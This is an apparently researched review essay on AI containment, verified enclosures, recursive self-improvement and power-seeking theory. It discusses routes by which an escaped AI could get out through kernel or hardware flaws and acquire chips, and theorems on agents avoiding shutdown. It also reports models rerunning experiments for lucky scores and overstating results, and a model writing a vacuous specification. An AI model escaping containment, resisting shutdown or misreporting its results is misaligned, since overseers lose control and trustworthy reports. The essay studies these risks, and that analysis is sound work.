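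The results were very different for programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers on such programs at time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

A superintelligence that knew how its checker worked could write programs of the second kind, so the low error rate on random programs offers little reassurance. But a gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly, because it can refuse any it can't verify. Pérez-Acle gives the example of eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of an operating system, whose verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. A self-referential trick won't get a program past such a gatekeeper, but some safe and useful programs will be refused too.

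### Building from proven parts

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, want developers to design AI so that they never have to decide whether an arbitrary system has a desired property. Developers would start with a few components that provably have the property and a few ways of combining them that provably preserve it. Every system they built from these would then have the property, and they could build infinitely many.

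Halting is the easiest property to guarantee in this way. A neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always halts, and so does any finite stack of such networks. If the input is L bits long, developers could in principle check the network's output for all 2^L inputs, though this would take far too long for any useful network.

Developers could instead check each output as it appears. Melo and his co-authors describe a judge, a function that takes the input and the proposed output and approves or rejects it. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a harmless substitute, so it can never produce an output that the judge would reject, whatever the network proposes. The hard part is writing the judge, because that requires expressing human values in a form that a computer can evaluate.

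The guarantee is also easy to lose. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an agent calls a language model repeatedly, and this loop may never end even though each call does. They recommend a hard limit on the number of steps, which makes questions about the agent decidable again. The answer may still be that the agent is unsafe, and finding it may take too long to be practical.

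A combination of harmless parts is also often harmful. A judge might approve ten purchases one at a time, although together they supply the ingredients of a poison. More generally, Anjana Rajan, a former US assistant national cyber director, says in the *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* that a whole system may be unpredictable even when each component behaves exactly as proved.

### Systems that modify themselves

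A proof about today's program may not apply to the program it turns itself into. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Under certain conditions, including that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, it is undecidable whether a program's successor keeps its status as safe or unsafe. Keeping that status counts as a property of the program's behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

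Gumbau Mezquita concludes that developers can have a lasting safety guarantee only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing. That goes further than the theorem. In one of the paper's own examples, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the rule that produces its successor deletes every answer except the one for input 0, so every successor is unsafe. Anyone who knows that the current version is safe can predict that the next one won't be. The question is undecidable in this example only because nobody can always tell whether the current version is safe.

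Developers would usually know something about the current version and could control changes to it, for instance by allowing only those that come with a machine-checked proof that the new version meets the same specification. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that limiting a system to a small set of permitted changes can keep the theorem from applying, but with some loss of the system's capacity to improve.

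The paper also has a simpler result about testing. A checker that only tests a program's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, and passes every program that behaves well on them, will always pass some program that behaves badly on other inputs. Developers who want certainty have to reason from the code, and nobody yet knows how to do that for the billions of numbers in a large neural network.

### The program inside and the enclosure around it

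Whether the program inside an enclosure is harmless is a different question from whether the enclosure will hold no matter what that program does. Alfonseca's theorem is about the first question. The second is about the enclosure, a fixed program that engineers write themselves and can keep small.

An enclosure could wait one minute and then print "yes" if the program inside has produced a 1, and "no" otherwise. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever produce a 1. But a few lines of code are enough to show that the enclosure prints either "yes" or "no" whatever program is inside it, including a superintelligence.

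The same reasoning applies to HaltHarm, which is dangerous only because it can carry out HarmHumans(). If the enclosure never executes that instruction, HaltHarm does no harm whether or not T halts, so the operators don't need to know whether it does. Being able to run every possible program isn't dangerous in itself, as the third step of the proof assumes when it treats T as harmless in isolation.

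Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if there is a way to stop it from acting when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. The two-word enclosure fails this test because it also blocks many harmless actions. Their theorem therefore rules out a perfect method for telling harmful from harmless behaviour, but not containment in the sense of letting a system affect the world only through permitted means. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* concludes more broadly that the containment problem is fundamentally unsolvable, but it defines complete control as including the ability to predict everything the AI does. An enclosure can limit what a system does even if no one can predict its actions.

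### Proving that an enclosure holds

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, carried out a proof of this kind for PocketFlow, a small agentic framework (the software that turns an AI's outputs into actions). They gave PocketFlow four kinds of action. The policy lets the AI read files only in one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

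Moon and Varshney model the AI as a procedure with no contents that may return any action. They first describe an abstract machine that obeys the policy for every sequence of actions. They then show that each step the framework can take matches a step of that machine, so the framework obeys the policy too. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, verified each part in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Because the proof covers every action the AI could choose, a more intelligent AI could not violate the policy within the framework either.

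The guarantee is only as good as the specification. Language models wrote both the specification and the proof. Moon and Varshney normally hid the framework's code from the step that wrote the safety property, so that the model couldn't simply describe what the code did. In one test with the code visible, the model left empty a field that should have recorded the agent's sensitive actions, so the safety rule for that field was true only because the field contained nothing that could break it. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's quality checks.

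The guarantee also assumes that the AI can affect the outside world only through the verified framework, but a bug in the operating system could open another way out. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that a researcher used an AI tool to find a flaw that had been in the Linux kernel since 2017. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls memory and keeps programs apart, so a flaw there can undo the protections that run on top of it.

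Engineers can also verify a kernel. According to Heiser (2026), seL4 was the first with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. It was small enough for this, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code at the time of the paper *seL4*. The main proof, which its developers completed in 2009, shows that the C code does what the specification requires and nothing else. Further proofs, for some types of processor, show that the kernel stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission.

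The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no case in more than 15 years of testing and use in which the verified code failed to meet its specification. Over the same period, engineers found defects in every kind of code that the proofs did not cover.

The Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to trust. The hardware must work as its makers describe and be free of tampering. About 340 lines of assembly code on one type of processor and about 1,200 lines that start the system must be correct. Devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. The proof that secrets stay secret doesn't cover timing, so a covert timing channel could remain. The proofs also stop applying if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

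Some of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) fixed a critical flaw that let a program with enough permissions crash the whole system, even in verified versions. The flaw was in the kernel's management of the processor's cache, which the proofs had assumed was correct. A more serious flaw, in an unverified version, could let a malicious program run its own code inside the kernel. The Foundation reports in *seL4 News* that later in 2026 Anthropic helped find further problems in code that the proofs don't cover.

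A superintelligence would presumably search the same places, and it might find a physical effect that nobody had thought to include in the hardware model. As long as the assumptions hold, no amount of intelligence would help it against the verified code. Defenders also have only a short list of assumptions to test, instead of millions of lines of code. Verification can therefore make an escape through software much less likely, but the hardware needs other protection, such as shielding and testing.

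Even a perfect enclosure would let harmful advice through. Moon and Varshney exclude deception and manipulation from their guarantee because their policy covers which actions an AI may take, not what its messages mean. The guarantee is strongest when the AI is permitted few actions. If one of those actions is running any command on the computer, the policy has almost nothing left to forbid.

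## Whether an escaped system would improve itself rapidly

A system that escaped might be only slightly more capable than the people who built it. According to the second premise, it would soon become far more capable, because it could do the research that improves AI.

### From Good to Chalmers

Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than every human at all intellectual work could design a better machine than any human could, since designing machines is intellectual work. That machine could design a better one still, and "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quote this passage and object to "unquestionably". The explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if research runs short of something other than intelligence.

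Yudkowsky later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement". As *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, he meant getting better at improving, not just getting better at a task. A program that learns to write better learning programs qualifies, unlike one that learns to play better chess.

In 2010 Chalmers broke the argument into premises that people could dispute one at a time:

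1. People will build AI at least as capable as a human.
2. If they do, AI more capable than any human will follow soon after.
3. If that happens, AI far more capable than any human will follow soon after.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably build human-level AI with a method they can extend, for example by adding computing power. The third premise depends on each generation designing the next, and Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He adds that a disaster or a deliberate decision to stop could interrupt the process at any step. He uses "soon after" to mean within decades, much slower than the explosion in most stories about escaped AI.

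How much the machines improve depends heavily on the assumption about proportional increases. If every generation is 10 per cent more capable than the one before, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the original. But if the gain starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, no generation will be more than about 21 per cent more capable than the original. Both sequences fit Good's description, since each machine designs a better one.

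### A model of the growth rate

Economists and AI researchers now frame the question in terms of software efficiency, the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do. If efficiency doubles, the same data centre can run twice as many AI systems doing research. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research ever done on it doubles. If r is 2, doubling that total makes software four times as efficient.

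Now suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Each time efficiency doubles, research goes twice as fast. The next doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, because the easier ideas have gone. So

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(1 − 1/r). The growth rate rises if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r is 1.

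At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first takes a year, the second takes nine and a half months and the third takes seven and a half. At r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so the second takes 16 months and the third nearly 22. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 4.4 years at r = 1.5 and more than 53 years at r = 0.7.

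At r = 1.5, the doubling times also add up to no more than 4.85 years, however many doublings there are. In the model, efficiency therefore becomes infinite before the end of the fifth year. It improves a millionfold in the first 4.80 years, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all happen in the next two and a half weeks.

That infinity comes from assuming that r never changes. But every task takes some minimum number of operations, and physics limits how many operations a chip can perform. An experiment that takes a day still takes a day even when ideas arrive a thousand times faster. As software approaches any of these limits, r falls below 1 and the acceleration ends.

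Rapid self-improvement could end much earlier if AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose training a model has two stages that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage no longer needed any computing, the other would still need as much as before, so overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, since the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones.

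An acceleration can be dangerous without going on forever, so its size matters more than whether it is mathematically infinite. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, therefore model not only r but also how much research speeds up when AI first takes it over and how far software still is from its limits.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect figures for both. Estimates of annual efficiency growth range from a factor of 1.5, for small models, to a factor of 10. The leading companies' staff has grown by a factor of two or three a year, and the supply of chips by a factor of about 3.3.

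If efficiency triples in a year while research effort grows 3.3 times, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 3.3, or about 0.9. If efficiency grows tenfold while effort only doubles, r is about 3.3. Available figures therefore fit both a slowdown and a very fast acceleration. The higher value is based on growth in the number of people doing research and leaves out the extra chips they used, so it is probably too high if the number of chips is fixed.

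Cunningham and colleagues also made a more direct calculation in September 2026, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many AI tests into one number. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that since coding agents came into use, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent, or about three-fifths of that threshold. They warn that the data are poor and that the 9 per cent figure has been rising.

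### Whether chips would hold it back

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If AI produces far more ideas than the available chips can test, most of them will have to wait. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) measures this constraint with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily extra research labour can make up for a shortage of chips.

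The table applies their formula to a laboratory that gives labour and chips equal weight. It shows how much total research effort grows when labour grows but the number of chips stays the same.

| Value of σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the effort | 2 times the effort |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times |

When σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however much labour is added. An explosion would then require new ideas to get easier to find as software improved, which Whitfill and Wu think implausible. When σ is above 1, an explosion only requires r to exceed 1. When σ is exactly 1, r has to exceed 2, given the equal weights used in the table.

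Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee, which gives an estimate of 2.58. But the largest models also grew, which made experiments near their size more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these experiments instead of raw computing, the estimate fell to about zero.

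The disagreement is about whether small experiments reliably predict results in large models. If they do, AI researchers could make a lot of progress with the chips they have by choosing small tests well. If many ideas have to be tried near full scale, even cleverer researchers will have to wait for chips. Whitfill and Wu can't settle this with 27 data points. They also had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing, and their lower estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed over the years.

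*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how a shortage of people could limit AI research, and leaves out shortages of chips for experiments. Better software can make AI cheaper to run, or it can let AI do research tasks that previously only humans could do. If every project needs both tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, making AI cheaper helps less and less as long as the human tasks hold up the work.

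### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have far too little evidence for such a large claim. Chalmers had pointed out that Turing was much better at designing machines than an ordinary person, which suggests that a modest increase in intelligence can bring a large increase in design ability. Thorstad replies that this comparison covers only the narrow range of human ability, so it can't show that the same holds far above that range, where nobody has any observations.

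Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The reply is that r already allows for this. An eighteenfold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort, and chip density doubled about 21 times over the same four decades, so r for chips was around 5. Chip progress still didn't explode, because companies had to hire every additional researcher, whereas better AI software would itself supply more research labour.

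He also objects that ability grows slowly even when computing power grows fast. Chess programs, for example, have gained roughly the same number of rating points each time their computing power doubled. But whether that growth counts as slow depends on the scale. On the usual chess scale, every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so steady gains in points are exponential gains in odds. There is no agreed scale for general intelligence that would show which description fits it better.

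Thorstad's remaining objections concern physical limits and bottlenecks, where the slowest stage of research sets the pace of the whole. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that the software engineer François Chollet has raised similar doubts about limits and diminishing returns. These objections are strong against growth that never stops but weaker against a burst of ten doublings, which would need r to stay above 1 only for a while and could still leave humans far behind.

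### What AI does for AI research now

The best evidence so far of AI speeding up AI development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent a small team into Anthropic for eleven weeks and concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

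*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's main estimate put Anthropic's rate of improvement at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

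For AI to double the pace of AI progress, it would have to speed up researchers' work by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that software would have to improve perhaps two or three times as fast, because progress also comes from more training compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find and arrives at roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report.

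That calculation also shows how hard the new pace is to sustain. If ideas get harder to find twice as fast, AI has to contribute more every month just to keep progress from slowing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. But a single doubling of the pace could come from either an acceleration that feeds itself or a one-time boost from a very good tool. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) makes the same point about self-improving systems generally. Gains over a few generations don't show that the gains will compound, and each new generation may take more resources to check.

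AI does much worse when it has to do research alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that the research group Epoch AI ran in October 2026. Two models had to invent a method for the later stages of training another model. Human researchers had recently published a good one, which neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on a graphics chip and no internet access.

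GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 per cent after an adjustment for slower training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced better scores, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. Newer models that already knew about the human method scored higher but still didn't match it.

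The test covers one discovery in one area of AI, so it can't show how often models would fail at others. Each model also had little computing time. The OpenRSI Index, a new set of tests for AI research agents, includes a training task that takes 20,864 chip-hours per run, about seven times what each model had in Epoch AI's test. Owen and Bye expect later models to do better, since models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

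Kirgis and colleagues found the same weakness in a study summarised in *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). They gave agents six days to work on the central questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who had written the papers gave the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had misjudged what was worth publishing and stuck with approaches that weren't working.

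More recent results suggest that the gap persists even as the models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's latest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models kept improving exponentially on some abilities. But METR's staff thought none of the evaluations the models had designed were useful.

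These findings are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because people there still choose the questions and discard the bad answers, and AI can make them much faster at their work without being able to replace them.

### What an escape would cost the system

A system that escaped today would lose access to its developer's researchers and data centre. A superintelligence wouldn't need the researchers' judgement, since by definition it would be better at AI research than they are, but it would still need the chips.

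In the model with fixed chips, research speed is proportional to the number of chips. A system at r = 1.5 that needed a month for its first doubling inside the laboratory would complete ten doublings in about four and a half months. If it escaped with access to only 1 per cent as many chips, each doubling would take 100 times as long. Its software would still improve at an accelerating rate, but ten doublings would take 36 years, which is far too slow to surprise anyone.

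An escaped system would therefore have to get more chips, and how hard that is depends on what it would use them for. Many experiments are cheap. For example, the 20,864 chip-hours in the OpenRSI task would cost about $52,000 at an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip-hour, and a system that could do skilled work online might earn that quickly.

Training a new leading model is much harder. A run of 10^26 operations, fewer than the largest models have needed, would occupy about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, if each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. The chips alone would draw about 20 megawatts, as much as a small town. They would also need fast connections between them, which thousands of hijacked home computers don't have. Whoever owned the data centre would have 100 days to notice and cut the power.

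The system might also discover less if it worked on a small scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that improved training algorithms cut the computing needed for large models by a factor of 2.5 a year, but for small models by a factor of only 1.5. At those rates, efficiency doubles every nine months on large models and every 21 months on small ones.

The system would have quicker ways to improve than training a successor. It could find ways to run its software with less computing power, write itself better tools, or copy advances from other laboratories. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year, with a factor of 10 coming from more efficient software and 2.5 from additional chips. An escaped system might keep up some of the efficiency gains on its own, but it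 would have to buy, rent or steal more chips.

An escaped system could also use its earnings to rent more chips, then use those chips to earn more. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model and expect it to be slower than the software loop, because it requires building chips and power stations. A single system could grow faster than the whole industry for a time by stealing or renting capacity that already exists. Eventually it would need new capacity and would have to wait for construction.

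If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to give a trained network the aims its designers intended, an escaped system that trained a stronger successor would also risk creating a rival with different aims. It might prefer to make copies of itself and run them faster, which is safer for it but offers less room for improvement. A superintelligence might work out how to control a successor's aims, but it would probably have to do so before a long chain of successors was worth the risk.

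### Improvement inside the laboratory

A system that improves before it escapes faces none of these obstacles. Its owner pays for the chips and electricity, supplies the training data, and employs people to fix whatever goes wrong. Owen and Bye note that leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers, so the system wouldn't have to hide what it was doing. If it had aims of its own, it could pursue them by influencing how the company trained the next model, and would have good reason to stay.

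The second premise therefore puts escape before rapid improvement, which is the less likely order. Rapid improvement is much more plausible inside a laboratory, and an escape or an ordinary release might follow. A system that got out after improving would already have the abilities it needed.

This order also makes containment harder, because an enclosure needs the long independent review that Babcock and colleagues recommend. If a laboratory progresses twice as fast as before, it makes what used to be a year's progress during a six-month review, and its newest model is then that far ahead of the one the experts began with.

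## Whether it would seek resources without limit

An escaped system that wanted to improve itself would need more chips. Chips, energy and money are instrumental goals, things an agent wants because they help it achieve its final goal, which it wants for its own sake. The third premise is that a superintelligence would seek resources whatever its final goal was, and that no amount would ever be enough.

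### Resources as a means to almost anything

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI of any design would tend to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they would be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

Omohundro's example in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) is a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid breaking into computers or robbing a bank to get them. It would also resist anyone who tried to unplug it, since an unplugged robot wins no games. It would prefer to get resources early, because it could use them for longer and keep rivals from having them.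 Most resources are in space, so Omohundro expects such systems to go there.

The chess robot does harm because nothing but chess counts toward its goal, not because it is hostile to people. Omohundro proposes building systems with cooperative goals and backing this up with laws and enforcement.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues for two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal can be, so a superintelligence might want only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals would help achieve so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

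Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no rivals would have uses for more than the computing power needed to run its own mind. With mature technology, it could turn matter and energy into whatever served its goal, including faster computers, backups and defences. Getting more would also take very little effort, because once it had launched one spacecraft that could copy itself, the copies would gather the resources. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet and to compute better ways of running it.

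Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent without easy ways to gather resources might not find them worth the effort, and one that started late might find that others had taken everything. He also says that nobody fully understands how an agent should act if it suspects that other superintelligences exist.

### Regions the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, expressed part of this argument mathematically. Their model universe is divided into regions. An agent acts in each region, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones, which it can spend in any region. The agent's utility function gives the outcome in each region a number, which is higher the better the outcome suits the agent's goal, and its total utility is the sum of these numbers.

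In their simplest example, each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get one unit of energy, which leaves a useless X in its place. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions.

Suppose there are two regions of four bits. People live in the first, which reads 1010, and they like it that way. The agent cares only about having 1s in the second, which reads 0000. If it uses only the second region, it can burn two bits to change the other two and finish with two 1s. If it burns the people's four bits instead, it can change all four of its own and finish with 1111. Its best plan therefore turns the people's region into XXXX.

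Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal plan takes something from a region when three conditions hold: the agent is indifferent to the region, taking resources from it returns at least as much as it uses, and those resources let the agent achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them. Slight concern for the region isn't enough to protect it. If the agent gave 1.5 points to leaving 1010 untouched, it would score 3.5 by leaving it untouched and 4 by burning everything. It would leave the people alone only if leaving their region untouched was worth more than 2 points to it.

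Strong concern can also go wrong if it isn't the kind people want. If an agent also wanted 1s in the first region and had nothing left to change in the second, it would burn one of the people's 0s to turn the other into a 1, leaving their region as 1X11.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a superintelligence that mines the asteroids would still have a reason to strip the Earth, unless doing so would use up more resources than it yields. They are replying to writers who expect it to leave humanity alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere. The agent in their model does trade, as other writers expect, but only while trade brings in more than force would, and Thompson's economic argument for restraint has the same limit.

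The agent in this model knows everything relevant and always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge no real system could do. Their results indicate what a powerful system would do if it worked out how, but not when a system with limited knowledge would start doing it.

### Keeping options open

Benson-Tilsen and Soares start from a given utility function. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, instead ask what would be best for most of the goals an agent might have. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, gets a reward in each, and always acts optimally. They define the power of a state as

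POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from state s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can no longer affect it. γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

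If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a permanent "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of one random reward. An agent that can move freely between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two rewards. With nine such states, its power is 9/10.

To find out what most goals favour, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states. Suppose a robot can enter the off state or either of two rooms, and stays wherever it goes. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 1 and 0 to these three states. Shutting down is best in the two where the off state gets the 3, and staying on is best in the other four. With 999 rooms and 1,000 different rewards, shutting down would be best in one case in 1,000.

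Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with the right symmetries, at least as many ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among states favour the action that keeps more options open as favour the alternative. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthens one of the results. In a small example environment, avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least three-quarters of the shufflings of any reward function.

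These theorems concern keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, and they say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power, as they define it, would disempower others.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the money less than the time it would take. An AI whose only goal was to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would have no reason to hoard resources, since that would delay the delivery.

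One reply is that a superintelligence could get resources at very little cost. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the cost small without assuming something about what the superintelligence wants.

He then tests the thesis by giving an agent random desires about entire possible histories of the world, including what the agent itself does in them. Such desires are equally likely to favour either of any two options. Some tendencies appear when the agent has more options or decides in several stages. It leans towards plans that leave less to chance and choices that give it more options later, and in many simple cases it is more likely than not to keep its current desires. He finds no general tendency towards acquiring resources or surviving.

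A preference for more choices can even work against survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, choose again. More of the possible plans begin with playing, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play. But an option can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

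Gallow and Turner's group get different results partly because they mean different things by a random goal. Turner and colleagues assign rewards to the states of a small environment. Gallow's agent may care about every detail of how things come about, so it is as likely to dislike gathering steel as to like what the steel would let it do. The article *Instrumental convergence* uses a third standard, which is whether something would serve most goals that have a short description. Computing as many digits of pi as possible and delivering the milk quickly are both such goals, but more computers would help only with the first. Whether resource-seeking is typical therefore depends on which goals AI systems acquire.

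Philosophers also dispute whether a rational agent has to keep its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require it to. If so, an agent could gather resources for a project and later drop the project, but the resources would still have been useful until then.

### How far an agent would go

Thorstad, who also criticised the case for an intelligence explosion, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) that even an agent that pursues power may not pursue enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent would cause the catastrophe only if it cared so little about anything else that it found permanently disempowering humanity acceptable.

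Thorstad also objects to the method of counting shuffled rewards. Suppose developers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. With two rooms and 998 sheep-counting states, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 998 out of 1,000 shuffles. By the earlier reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. So either developers can remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland, or the number of available states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

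Thorstad favours the second conclusion. Someone who could help an old woman across the road might also rob, blackmail or murder her. Listing more crimes increases the number of shufflings that favour a crime, but it doesn't make that person more likely to commit one.

Dreamland is a strong objection to predicting behaviour by counting states, but a much weaker one to Omohundro's argument. His chess robot has a particular goal, and more computers would help it reach that goal, while counting sheep wouldn't. The question is then whether training will produce anything like the chess robot.

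Thorstad thinks a superintelligence is unlikely to seek resources without limit if it understands human values as well as language models do. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model could identify the right answer, but it is weaker evidence of what a far more capable system would do because, as MIRI warns, a system can give approved answers without having the intended aims.

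Sharadin (2024) argues that the alarming conclusions people draw from instrumental convergence run into a problem over what it means for an action to promote a goal. He considers two accounts of promotion and concludes that both undermine those conclusions.

### What kind of power an agent would want

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, that it can bring about. If one position allows everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, practically any expected-utility maximiser that prefers some outcomes to others will choose it.

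Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows how satisfied two agents could expect to be, on a scale from 0 to 1.

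| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are perfect and one is worthless | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is perfect and nine are worthless | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the other wants a better chance of the one good outcome. No ranking of the positions by power could predict both choices.

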